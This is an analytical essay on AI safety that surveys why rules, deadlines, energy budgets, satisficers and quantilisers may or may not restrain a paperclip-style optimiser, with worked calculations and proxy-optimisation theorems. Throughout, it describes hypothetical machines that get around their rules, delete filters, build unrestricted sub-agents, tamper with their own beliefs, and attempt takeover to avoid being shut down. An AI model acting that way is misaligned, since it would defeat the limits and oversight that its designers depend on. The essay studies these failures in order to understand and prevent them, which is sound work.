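If people can't state all their values, they could perhaps forbid the worst outcomes. In *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* (2011), a LessWrong discussion, someone asked why rules like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics wouldn't be enough. One commenter replied with an example in which the machine doesn't try to escape its rules. Clippy, a paperclip maximiser with a sincere aversion to murder, could still encase everyone in carbonite, which keeps a character alive in *Star Wars*, to stop them interfering with production. Nobody would die, so the aversion wouldn't prevent it. The commenter blamed the designers for saying "don't murder" when they meant "don't do anything bad".

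A longer list could include carbonite and ten thousand other things, but the commenter doubted that any list would be exhaustive and asked what the ancient Romans would have written. They might not have thought to forbid radiation that causes cancer. They would certainly have omitted a ban on slavery, since they kept slaves, and a machine bound to their list would have stopped them from correcting it later. Another commenter pointed out that Roman law forbade enslaving free-born people and allowed owners to free their slaves. If anything, this makes the example more worrying, because the Romans could have written a careful rule about slavery that preserved the institution.

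Prohibitions also need exceptions. We don't want machines to disable people, but most of us would make an exception for a gunman in the middle of a massacre. The commenter argued that a machine needs the values behind both rules to know when one should yield to the other. Once it has all of those values, you can tell it to make paperclips without causing anything we'd consider a horrifying catastrophe, and it will comply.

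This is a strong argument against handing the future to a machine with a list of moral rules, but it is less persuasive against limits on a particular job. A Roman order for a thousand nails by the Ides of March can end on that date even if the buyer approves of slavery. A nail-making machine that never disables anyone won't stop a gunman, which is a real loss, but the town is no worse off than it would be without the machine.

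Another reply in the same discussion argued that safeguards need not be perfect. Designers could forbid certain means outright, or make the machine consult humans whenever it calculates a suspiciously high utility. On this view, designers should judge a safeguard by how much it changes the probability of disaster, which a bad safeguard can raise.

### The closest permitted plan

Adding prohibitions would still reduce the danger steadily if each one sent the machine back to a random plan. There is a reason to expect something worse. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the behaviour somebody bans was probably a high-scoring one, since the AI had already chosen it. Plans that resemble it tend to score well for the same reasons. If $\Pi$ is the set of available plans and $B$ the set of banned ones, the planner now chooses

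$$\pi' = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi \setminus B} U(\pi)$$

and the result often lies just outside $B$.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI that maximises human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. With more computing power, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers deduct 100 points for that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug they haven't penalised. The programmers ban all psychoactive drugs, and the AI plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin. After they block that, it considers paying humans to administer it, then running an advertising campaign. The programmers penalise persuasion too, and the AI goes back to its earlier tasks.

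All seems well until the AI is too capable for anyone to edit against its will. It then notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates. Its earlier behaviour showed only that it hadn't yet thought of this option.

Arbital's argument depends on three conditions. The AI has to search for plans by their results, the domain has to be too rich for anyone to check every neighbouring plan, and the AI must lack an exact definition of what people value there. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition. If you forbid the centre square, you can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent to it. Chess is much richer, but it fails the third condition because a program can have an exact definition of a win, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of good play. The same pattern already occurs when people obey the letter of a new law while defeating its purpose.

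A commenter on the Arbital page agreed with most of this but doubted that reasonable people would build a system to maximise something and then rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties. Someone replied that advanced agents will probably search a rich space of solutions for a maximum, even if their designers start with a different method.

The kind of limit also affects how bad the closest permitted plan is. A ban on heroin rules out one method but leaves the reason for using it intact, so the closest alternative may be another opiate. An energy budget restricts the total energy used, whatever the method. If the limit is 100 kilowatt-hours, the closest alternative to a plan that uses 101 is one that uses 100, which is still a small plan.

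### Whether small errors are catastrophic

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace questions whether imperfect values would lead to anything so extreme. She thinks "fragile" is an odd word for Yudkowsky's examples, which remove a whole component of value, such as boredom. Human faces would be fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Image generators almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Grace thinks that forgetting boredom is a similar mistake, made by someone writing down human values from memory. A system that learns from a lot of data should instead make smaller errors across all the components.

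A simple calculation illustrates her disagreement with Yudkowsky. Suppose a future's value is the product of ten components, each between 0 and 1. If any component is zero, the future has no value, as Yudkowsky says. If all ten are 0.95, about 60% of the value remains, which is a large loss but far from total. So value can be extremely sensitive to omissions yet fairly tolerant of small errors.

The comparison with faces is imperfect because an image generator produces typical faces, while a maximiser looks for whatever scores highest. If the learned score is slightly wrong in most places and badly wrong in a few, an intensive search may find one of those few. Small errors on typical examples therefore don't guarantee a small error on the future the machine chooses.

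Grace also argues that human values cover a region, since people would probably still disagree after thinking carefully, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the thinking went. Control by an AI whose values fell within that region needn't be worse, on average, than control by some other human. She calls the distance between an AI's values and human ones $d$, and thinks $d$ could be very small with enough data. She takes one exception seriously, a system that develops other goals and pretends to share ours until it is free to act. Its $d$ could be almost anything. Nobody knows how small $d$ has to be, and she accepts that even a tiny difference in some directions might be disastrous.

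She also suggests that an AI's goals may be short-term. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to gather resources for playing better chess in future. People rarely plan a century ahead, so companies may have little incentive to train machines that do.

A short horizon helps most if the machine ignores later events altogether, since giving them less weight may not be enough. If a machine discounts the future by 10% a year, a paperclip made in a hundred years counts for about 0.00003 of one made today. A plan that yields a trillion paperclips in a hundred years is therefore still worth about 27 million today, far more than the million an ordinary factory might produce this year.

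### All human values, or a few limits

Fragility is a claim about a future that a goal system shapes. *Value is Fragile* ends with the image of humanity letting go of a steering wheel. If a machine takes control of everything and its goal leaves out consciousness, the universe may well end up worthless. The same omission does very little harm in a machine that makes a million paperclips and stops, because people remain in charge.

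Making a good future therefore takes more information than avoiding a catastrophe. To make the best future, a machine has to know which of countless outcomes people would prefer, but it can avoid a catastrophe by staying within any set of outcomes that contains no catastrophes, even if that set leaves out many good ones. Arbital observes that the single word "poisonous" describes a boundary that is extremely complicated at the level of molecules. But a menu of bread and water is easy to describe and well within what is safe for nearly everyone. Arbital recommends a similar approach, in which AIs choose from approved kinds of plan instead of from everything that nobody has banned.

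The same approach gives a better wish for the burning house. You could ask for your mother to be alive and uninjured on the pavement within ten minutes, with nobody else hurt and nothing used beyond what a fire crew would bring. The dog might still die, and your mother might have nightmares. But the wish rules out the gas explosion, the fall from the window and the nuclear weapon, even though it contains only a small part of human morality.

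Yudkowsky could answer that a clever enough device would find a terrible outcome that satisfies even this wish, and that our failure to think of one doesn't prove him wrong. He also says, and this seems right, that the difficulty grows when a wish is "longer-term or wider-range" than a rescue. *Chaining the evil genie*, which made the case for combining limits in 2022, argues that for most tasks they can make a takeover too hard without crippling the work, because taking over the world involves many steps that the task doesn't. This is plausible for a paperclip factory but much less so for a machine that runs an economy for fifty years, where almost any short list of limits would either forbid much of the work or permit something the people who wrote it would hate.

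## Whether limits on time, space and energy make an optimiser stop

A rule against making more than 10,000 paperclips a day might do little to restrain a paperclip maximiser. According to a reply in *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, the machine still scores higher with more paperclips, so it has a reason to delete the rule or build another maximiser without it. It could also make giant paperclips that break up into millions of small ones, or attach the Earth to a motor and spin it until a day lasts a fraction of a second.

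This rule is an external limit, which restricts a system without being part of its objective. The alternative is an internal limit, which designers write into the objective so that breaking it counts as failure. A machine has no reason to get around an internal limit, though it may still do a lot of damage while keeping to it.

### Rules and targets

Someone in the same discussion asked how a rule differs from what the machine wants. A commenter answered with the example of two businessmen in a country that takes half of everyone's earnings in tax. The first wants as much money as possible, so he sets up a legal arrangement with a foreign tax shelter. The second is a patriot who likes paying tax because it helps his country, so he never looks for a shelter.

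Suppose a businessman and a patriot each earn $1,000,000, taxed at 50%, and a shelter would hide $400,000 of it from tax for a fee of $40,000. Without the shelter, each man keeps $500,000. With it, he pays $300,000 in tax and keeps $660,000. If the businessman's objective counts only the money he keeps, the shelter is worth $160,000 to him. If the patriot's counts a dollar of tax as highly as a dollar kept, the shelter only loses him the $40,000 fee. Both men face the same law, and the patriot could be just as clever as the businessman.

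Another commenter argued that optimisers in general reject plans that miss their target, because that is what optimising for a target means. They have no similar reason to reject a plan that gets around a constraint, and will choose that plan if it leads closer to the target. The commenter compared external rules to compulsions. A kleptomaniac who believes in property rights may try therapy or medication to stop stealing, while a professional thief won't. People have found some clever ways around their own compulsions, so a machine a thousand times smarter, and built to modify itself, would presumably get past its rules very quickly.

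A critic who shared Kruel's view of limits thought it was anthropomorphic to expect a machine programmed to "optimise X for ten seconds" to treat "optimise X" as its real aim and "for ten seconds" as an obstacle. Somebody else asked why the machine shouldn't instead treat making paperclips as a constraint on its real aim of not murdering anyone.

These questions can be answered without deciding what the machine *really* wants. The commenter who had brought up compulsions agreed that if "X for ten seconds" is the target, the machine will look for plans that achieve it. The wording still needs care, because a machine that does X for twenty seconds has also done X for ten. When the critic explained that the limits were meant to be part of what the machine optimises, the other commenter agreed. Both wanted the target to include everything important, and they had been arguing about "failsafes"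 outside it.

The difference can be very small on paper. In one scheme from the thread, a machine gets a point for every paperclip that exists, and a separate rule permits it to make ten a day. In the other, it gets a point for each paperclip it makes, up to ten points a day. If $N$ is the number of paperclips in existence and $m_t$ is the number the machine makes on day $t$, the two objectives are

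$$U_1 = N \qquad\text{and}\qquad U_2 = \sum_t \min(m_t, 10)$$

with the rule $m_t \le 10$ standing outside $U_1$. Now suppose the machine could build a second machine that makes 1,000 paperclips a day. Under $U_1$ this adds 1,000 points a day, and the first machine can go on obediently making its ten. Under $U_2$ the second machine adds nothing. The commenter who proposed the schemes doubted that anything like circumvention would occur under $U_2$, but expected the machine to wipe out all life anyway, to protect its future production. The sum over days has no end, so every extra day of operation is worth up to ten more points. $U_2$ has an internal limit on daily quantity and none on time.

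Some external limits are stronger than the 10,000-a-day rule. Suppose a planner rejects every plan that exceeds an energy budget before it compares the scores of the rest. If this filter applies to whole plans, the planner rejects "delete the filter, then draw a gigawatt" because the plan as a whole uses too much energy. But if the filter applies to one action at a time, it allows the deletion, which uses almost no energy.

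The thread has a nice example of this weakness from Isaac Asimov's story *Little Lost Robot*. A robot that mustn't injure people, but may allow them to come to harm, could put someone in deadly danger while it is still able to save them, and then not bother. Neither step breaks the rule. (In the story this is only a character's speculation, and it never happens.)

### Checking without end

Even if designers put a quantity in the objective, the over-verification problem could lead an optimiser to demand unlimited resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making the last one, the machine can't be completely certain that it has succeeded, because it might have miscounted or have false memories of the whole production run. Another check would make success slightly more probable, so checking has a higher expected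 score than switching off, and more computers would allow better checks.

*A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes Bostrom's earlier version of the argument, which uses 32 paperclips. In that version, the agent keeps acquiring resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". Most of the argument depends on this condition.

Let the goal be worth 1 if the machine achieves it and 0 if not. Suppose the chance of a miscount is one in a million, each check cuts that chance tenfold, and the machine can correct any mistake it finds. After $n$ checks, the gain from one more is

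$$10^{-(6+n)} - 10^{-(7+n)} = 0.9 \times 10^{-(6+n)}$$

which never reaches zero. If checking costs nothing, the agent never stops. Now charge it one billionth of the goal's value per check. The first check gains 900 billionths, the second 90 and the third 9. The fourth would gain only 0.9 billionths, less than it costs, so the agent stops after three.

The exact size of the penalty matters little. If it were a million times smaller, the agent would make nine checks instead of three. But because the penalty is the same for every check, however large, the agent could take over every computer on Earth for one enormous check and incur the same one-billionth penalty as for a glance at the loading bay.

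A penalty for using resources works better. Suppose each kilowatt-hour lowers the machine's score by a billionth of the goal's value. When the remaining chance of error is one in a million, even perfect certainty is worth only a millionth of that value, so the machine will never use more than 1,000 kilowatt-hours to get it. This limit also covers methods of checking that nobody has thought of. A commenter on the puzzle recommended a penalty of this sort, and said it should also apply to any agents the machine makes to act on its behalf. Otherwise, the machine could avoid the penalty by giving the recount to one of those agents.

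Another commenter expected the machine to make spare paperclips, which is a milder problem. If the goal is at least a million good paperclips and 1% come out defective, the machine needs to make about 1,010,100 to get a million good ones on average. Making another 700 reduces the chance of falling short to less than one in a billion, so the spares are slightly wasteful but hardly amount to runaway production.

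A critic in *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* raised a more general difficulty. A machine that optimises right up to a limit has to measure how close it is to that limit. Unless its designers also limit the resources it spends on measuring, it will use everything it has to measure more accurately. If they do, it has to measure how close it is to the second limit, which requires a third, and so on, in "an infinite tower of limits".

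Whether a limit needs a second limit on checking it depends on what the first one restricts. A cap on paperclips doesn't limit how often a machine counts them, because counting uses up no paperclips. An energy budget does limit measurement, because reading an electricity meter uses electricity. If a machine has 100 kilowatt-hours for everything, including measurement, it gains nothing by using two of them to find out whether it has one left. If it may already have gone over, measuring again would add to any excess. An energy budget therefore needs no second budget above it, provided the first has no exemptions. The same is true of time, since checking a clock takes time.

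### Deadlines and the quart of milk

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for the agent to hoard resources, improve its own mind or use your atoms for something else, because that would delay the milk. Gallow uses the example to show that some goals give an agent no reason to do these things, but he doesn't take it as evidence that most goals are like this.

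The example works until the milk arrives. The over-verification problem then returns, because the agent might have brought the wrong carton, or only seemed to bring one. "As soon as possible" leaves open whether late milk ever becomes worthless. If the score is one divided by the number of minutes you wait, milk that arrives after a year still scores about two millionths, so the agent could gain by discovering a mistake months later and going back to the shop. If the score instead starts at 100 and falls by one point a minute to a minimum of zero, the order has an unstated deadline of 100 minutes.

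An explicit deadline removes the problem because checking is worthwhile only if the result could lead the agent to do something that improves its score. If the goal is to get a quart of milk within ten minutes, then by the eleventh minute the milk has either arrived in time or it hasn't, and no amount of computing power can change that. The same is true of a goal to make a million paperclips by midnight.

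This requires the score to depend on whether the milk was delivered, not on the agent's confidence that it was. If the designers reward the agent for being 99.9999% sure that it delivered the milk, it can still raise its score long after the deadline by checking or, as a commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* warned, by tampering with its own beliefs.

The deadline removes a tiny incentive that would have lasted forever, but it creates a much stronger one for ten minutes, during which the agent may try very hard. Suppose ordinary driving gives a 95% chance of delivering the milk in time, and jumping red lights raises that to 99%. The gain is four percentage points, 40,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million chance of a miscount.

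This is a good trade for most machines. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, notes that short horizons and goals that take few resources to meet make long-term investment less valuable than getting on with the job. An agent with ten minutes to fetch milk gains nothing from a power station that takes five years to build. Ten minutes could still be long enough to disrupt traffic if the agent already controls the traffic lights or can quickly get control of them. When the time is up, the agent has no reason to continue, but it also has no reason to undo what it has done, so any lights it left green in all directions would stay green.

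A repeated order is harder to judge, but it seems to discourage endless checking. Suppose the goal is exactly ten million paperclips every year, with no final year. Seizing the whole planet's computers to recount last year's clips would put later years at risk, since people might resist and win. If a few recounts have already reduced the chance of a miscount to one in a billion, and a seizure has even a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking next year's production, the agent stands to lose a thousand times what it could gain.

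It doesn't discourage the agent from protecting its future, which was the problem with the ten-a-day machine. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the owners close the factory permanently. The agent can expect to meet its quota for about 99 more years. If a successful takeover would guarantee production for 100,000 years and a failed one would end it immediately, the takeover is worth attempting at any chance of success above about 0.1%.

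If the same factory has a five-year contract, it can expect to meet 4.85 of its five quotas without drastic action, so a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success exceeds 97%. Changing only the end date, with the same agent, owners and yearly risk of closure, makes the required chance of success nearly a thousand times higher. This is about the best argument for deadlines, although a superintelligent machine might really have a 97% chance of succeeding.

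*Chaining the evil genie* suggests in passing that an almost omnipotent machine might be less likely to kill everyone, since people would be less of a threat to it. This argument is weak if the goal is open-ended, because the machine could still use people and their surroundings as material. It is more persuasive for a bounded goal, where possible interference may be the machine's only reason to worry about people.

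### Energy and space

A limit on energy restricts everything the machine does, including its checks and its last-minute efforts. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed limiting the total energy a machine expends, or the matter it moves, and counting all activity under its control. The commenter thought a limit on the *rate* would be more likely to go wrong. This seems right, because a machine restricted to one kilowatt can use 8,760 kilowatt-hours every year, with no limit on the total. If the total were limited to 100 kilowatt-hours, the machine would have to stop after just over four days at that rate.

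The phrase "under its control" brings back the problem of how far to trace a plan's effects. A robot the machine builds and operates should obviously count, but it is less clear whether one it builds and sells to the neighbours should. The machine could also still do harm that takes little energy.

Another commenter suggested adding a cap on the processor cycles the machine may use for planning and a boundary it mustn't cross, and letting it settle for 89% to 95% certainty. The commenter also pointed out that Bostrom discusses similar suggestions at length and still considers such a machine extremely difficult to constrain. A cap on planning makes the machine less likely to find an exotic loophole, but also less likely to detect that an ordinary plan is about to hurt somebody.

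Limits on space are easy to misread. "Make paperclips in the workshop" could mean that only paperclips in the workshop count towards the score, or that the machine may act only in the workshop. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) includes a theorem that shows how much the designers' choice between these two limits matters.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a set of regions. The agent's total score is the sum of its scores for each region, and it can use resources from one region to act in another. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its score. The paper proves that every optimal strategy still takes resources from such a region if doing so yields at least as many resources as it uses and allows a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without that region's resources.

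Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can burn a bit to get one unit of energy, and it can use a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions contain enough 0s, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about. They ask the reader to suppose that humans live in that region.

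Counting only the paperclips inside the workshop does not protect the rest of the world, because the machine can still take all the steel and power in the surrounding county to make paperclips and store them there.

The words "enough 0s" also matter. Suppose the ignored region has 100 bits left to burn, and there are only five 0s everywhere else. Burning five bits then gives the agent enough energy for the highest possible score. Burning all 100 would score the same, so the agent is indifferent between the two. This is roughly the position of a machine that has filled its quota. It would be risky to rely on how the agent breaks this tie, because a tiny chance of error could lead it to burn more, though a tiny penalty for using energy could counteract that.

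A limit on where the machine may *act* is much stronger, at least if it is internal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend their theorem to an agent that cares slightly about what happens in a region. The agent still takes the region's resources if it can gain more by using them elsewhere than it could possibly lose in the region. Designers can reverse this comparison by making the penalty for disturbing anything outside the workshop larger than any possible gain from doing so. Like the penalty for deaths, this penalty is much easier to set if the value of the paperclips has a cap.

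Somebody then has to define "disturbing anything", because even ordinary paperclip production affects its surroundings. The wire arrives on a lorry, the machines make noise, and a customer takes the paperclips away. In the model, one region can affect another only through the agent's resources, but the paper describing it acknowledges that real physics has no such boundaries. Most proposals for penalising side effects are attempts to define a disturbance.

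### Settling for enough

All these limits apply to a machine that looks for the best plan its objective allows. Designers could instead build one that doesn't look for the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1956 that an agent could satisfice, meaning that it carries out any plan whose expected score passes some threshold. If the threshold is $\tau$, a satisficer accepts any plan $\pi$ with

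$$E[U \mid \pi] \ge \tau$$

Most of the time, people seem to find an answer that is good enough and move on to the next problem, as a commenter on *Superintelligence 12* put it. For example, an investor screens out most of the bad shares and thinks harder about the few that remain, without working out a probability distribution for every company on the market.

A certainty threshold can stop a machine without creating another infinite regress. Suppose a machine is programmed to halt once it is 99% certain that it has made its 32 paperclips. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* points out that the machine doesn't also have to be certain that it is 99% certain. The program halts when the machine reaches that level of certainty, whether or not it has any beliefs about its own beliefs, just as a thermostat can switch off at 20 degrees without checking that its thermometer is right.

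Halting is also harder to define than it looks. If a machine can copy or rewrite itself, its designers have to specify which later programs should halt with it. One commenter followed this to the absurd conclusion that a machine told to stop everything it has programmed, even indirectly, may have to kill us all, since it will have influenced us somehow just by existing in the same world.

The main problem with satisficers is that the threshold excludes bad plans but not excessive ones. Suppose a satisficer needs an expected 900,000 paperclips out of a possible million. Running the factory normally gives 950,000. Building a second, very powerful AI and setting it to maximise paperclips gives 999,999. Both plans meet the threshold, and nothing in the definition makes the satisficer prefer the factory. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call building such a sub-agent "a surefire way to satisfice".

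The designers could add a preference among the plans that meet the threshold. One commenter on the puzzle describes an agent that chooses among these plans at random, perhaps favouring "do nothing" or "self-destruct" when either is available. This is sensible for an agent that has already finished. But if no plan meets the threshold, the agent does whatever makes success most likely, and the commenter points out that it then has a reason to turn itself into an optimiser. A satisficer that can't quite reach its threshold may be the most dangerous kind, so it would be wise to set the threshold low.

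The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise alternative, the quantiliser. The designers start from a base distribution, which gives the probability that an unremarkable person, such as an ordinary factory manager, would choose each plan. The quantiliser ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the highest-scoring ones whose probabilities add up to $q$, and picks one of these at random in proportion to the original probabilities. With $q = 0.1$, it acts as the manager would in the best 10% of cases.

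This gives a guarantee that a satisficer lacks. Let $\gamma(\pi)$ be the probability of plan $\pi$ in the base distribution and $Q(\pi)$ its probability under the quantiliser. Discarding the other plans can multiply the probability of any remaining one by at most $1/q$, so $Q(\pi) \le \gamma(\pi)/q$. If $c(\pi)$ is any cost that is never negative, then

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_\pi Q(\pi)\,c(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_\pi \gamma(\pi)\,c(\pi) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c]$$

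The expected value of $c$ is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the base distribution. This holds even if nobody specifies $c$. It could measure harm to the river or to something the designers forgot, provided ordinary managers rarely do much of that harm.

Suppose one in a million of a manager's plans ends in disaster. With $q = 0.1$, the quantiliser's chance of disaster is at most one in 100,000. A maximiser's chance is 100% if the disastrous plan has the highest score. The bound also applies to building a powerful paperclip maximiser, the plan that was a problem for the satisficer. If a manager has a one-in-a-billion chance of building one, the quantiliser's chance is at most one in 100 million.

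The loss of usefulness is small for ordinary work. Suppose managers' plans are equally likely to yield any number of paperclips from 0 to 1,000 an hour, averaging 500. The top tenth of plans ($q = 0.1$) averages 950. Reducing $q$ to 0.001 raises that average only to 999.5, but it raises the bound on the probability of disaster a hundredfold, to one in 1,000.

A quantiliser is much less useful for work that needs a rare idea, because the factor of $1/q$ restricts good plans as well as bad ones. If one manager in ten million would think of a design that makes the factory a hundred times as productive, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ chooses it at most once in a million attempts. To choose it every time, $q$ has to be one in ten million. The bound on the probability of disaster is then 10, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. If a brilliant plan and a catastrophic one are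 equally unusual and both score well, the quantiliser is equally likely to choose either.

The base distribution also needs to be reasonably safe. If most managers dump waste in the river, the quantiliser may well do so too. The bound is easy to lose when a job has many steps. Choosing a whole plan with $q = 0.1$ multiplies the probability of any particular plan by at most ten. Choosing each of ten steps separately, with the same $q$, can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by $10^{10}$. To keep the factor at ten, the machine has to choose the whole plan at the start, including what it will do if the wire runs out.

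## What optimisation does to values the objective omits

Russell wrote that an optimiser will "often" set variables that its objective omits to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which this always happens, and further conditions under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. These conditions matter because much of the disagreement about paperclip maximisers is about whether they hold.

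### The model

In the model, a person's utility $U$ rises with each of $L$ attributes of the world. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only $J$ of those attributes, where $J < L$, and rises with each of them. All $L$ attributes draw on a shared resource. The function $R(s)$ gives the amount by which state $s$ exceeds the available supply. It rises with every attribute, and only states with $R(s) \le 0$ are possible. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The model treats the robot as a black box that keeps improving the proxy until the proxy is as close as possible to its maximum.

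Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. The proof is short. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy score, so the state would not be final.

This proof works only if the proxy is open-ended, since a robot that has reached its highest possible score has no use for the freed resource. Every omitted attribute must also compete with the proxy for something, as the river did with the paperclip plant. Friendship between the neighbours may not, since it contains no material the plant could use. A defender of the argument would answer that the neighbours themselves use land, food and electricity, and that a strong enough optimiser could find a use for all three.

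### Four attributes, two of them omitted

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a company that recommends content to its users. The company cares about advertising revenue ($A$), engagement quality ($B$), content diversity ($C$) and community well-being ($D$), and its utility is $A+B+C+D$. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so $A^2+B^2+C^2+D^2$ can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the company tells its system to maximise $A+B$.

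Suppose the floors are all zero and the company starts at $(1,1,7,7)$, with a diverse, contented community and little revenue. This uses the whole supply, since $1+1+49+49=100$. If the system keeps $A$ equal to $B$ and $C$ equal to $D$ as it goes, the company's utility is

$$U = 2A + 2\sqrt{50 - A^2}$$

The sum of the four attributes starts at 16, rises to 20 when each equals 5, and falls to 14.14 when $A$ and $B$ reach 7.07 and $C$ and $D$ reach 0.

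Utility rises and then falls because each further increase in an attribute uses more of the resource. Raising $A$ from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. At first, giving up a little diversity adds a lot of revenue. By the end, the system is giving up a lot of diversity for a little revenue, and it continues because its score doesn't include diversity.

Along this path, the company becomes worse off than when it started only once $A+B$ passes 14, out of a maximum of 14.14, so nearly all the harm comes from the last 1% of the proxy score. A system that stopped as soon as $A+B$ reached 12 would leave the company with a utility of 19.48. But it has to stop at the first such state it reaches, since $(6,6,0,0)$ also gives $A+B=12$.

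The damage also depends on how the attributes combine. If utility is their product instead of their sum, one attribute at zero reduces total utility to zero, as in Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value. The table shows both versions and the effect of forbidding the system to let $C$, or both $C$ and $D$, fall below 3.

| Case | State | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 | 49 |
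| Best possible | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | 625 |
| Maximise A+B | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 0 |
| Same, with C and D at least 3 | (6.40, 6.40, 3, 3) | 18.81 | 369 |
| Same, with only C at least 3 | (6.75, 6.75, 3, 0) | 16.49 | 0 |

Yudkowsky's side can point to the last row, where the designers thought of three of the four things they cared about and the system kept to their limit, but the result is still worthless under the product. Kruel's side can point to the sum version, where no result is nearly so bad. Forgetting half of what matters leaves the company with 12% less utility than it started with, and a single limit on diversity leaves it slightly better off than before. Kruel's side can also point to the row with two limits. A limit of 3 is far below the ideal value of 5, but it preserves more than half of the best possible product. The designers needed to remember $C$ and $D$ without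 knowing exactly how much each was worth.

The designers may not even need to remember the omitted values. Suppose they let the system redirect only 10 of the 100 units of the resource, and say nothing about diversity or well-being. From $(1,1,7,7)$, the system can then take 5 units each from $C$ and $D$, which raises the sum to 18.17 and the product to 264. From $(5,5,5,5)$, where any change is for the worse, the same transfer reduces the sum only to 19.90 and the product to 600. This is the strongest argument for limits on energy and space, because they protect values that nobody listed.

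But it protects only the values that would take much of the budget to remove. If the company starts at $(7,7,1,1)$, diversity and well-being total only 2 units, so the system can remove both and have most of its budget left. Removing them reduces the product of the four numbers from 49 to zero.

If the proxy is capped so that the score stops rising once $A+B$ reaches 10, a system following the path above can't gain by going beyond $(5,5,5,5)$, which happens to be the best state. But $(5,5,0,0)$ gets the same score. A small penalty for disturbing $C$ and $D$ would make $(5,5,5,5)$ score higher, but someone would have to think of including it.

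### How low the floors are

In the company's case the damage stops at 14.14 because no attribute can go below zero. Theorem 2 covers cases where attributes can go lower. Its condition is that for every utility level $u$, the set of states that the resource permits, ignoring the floors, and that are worth at least $u$ is compact. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that the resource doesn't permit or that is worth less than $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for any incomplete proxy and any $u$, a low enough floor under an omitted attribute guarantees that optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below.

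Compactness ensures that one of the states worth at least $u$ has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute a little and raise one in the proxy, unless a floor prevents it. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least $u$, so it must be worth less than $u$. A robot seeking the highest score therefore leaves the states worth at least $u$ and does not return.

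In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives an example in which utility is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can fall below zero. The available resources permit any state where $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. An optimiser that uses $x$ alone as its proxy ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and no beauty, so utility is also about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at $(3,3)$, where utility was 6, but a gain if it started at $(2,2)$, where utility was 4.

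If beauty can instead fall to $-100$, the optimiser takes it all the way down, which raises $x$ from 4.25 to 4.32. This gives up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 of happiness and leaves total utility at about $-96$. Whether this can happen in the real world depends on the attribute. The diversity of a website's content can't fall below zero, whereas well-being can arguably fall far below it.

As Neth points out, the harm comes from the low floor, so compactness alone doesn't show that optimising a proxy will do any harm. Requiring compactness also excludes too many cases. If there is any limit to how bad things can get, every state meets a low enough $u$, so the set is unbounded and the theorem doesn't apply, though an optimiser could still ruin nearly everything people have.

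Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance to replace compactness. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Theorem 1 then ensures that optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. In the product version of the company's problem, Actual Balance holds from any start where all four attributes are above zero. In the sum version it fails at $(1,1,7,7)$, because a state with no well-being could still be worth 17.32. The company still ends up worse off, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for harm.

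These results describe where optimisation leads if it continues, but none specifies how long that takes. A machine with a week to work may not get far enough for them to matter.

### When small errors stay small

There is also a theorem on the other side. Let $G(\pi)$ be how good plan $\pi$ really is and $S(\pi)$ the score the proxy gives it, on the same scale. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for any plan available to the machine. If $\pi_S$ is the plan with the highest proxy score and $\pi_G$ is the plan that is really best, then

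$$G(\pi_G) \le S(\pi_G) + \varepsilon \le S(\pi_S) + \varepsilon \le G(\pi_S) + 2\varepsilon$$

If every plan's score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true worth, the machine's choice is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use this bound to qualify the claim that a tiny mistake in a goal can lead to disaster. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the worst case is a plan worth 100 and a plan worth 98 that both score 99. If the machine picks the second plan, the loss is 2, and more intelligence or a longer search can't make it larger.

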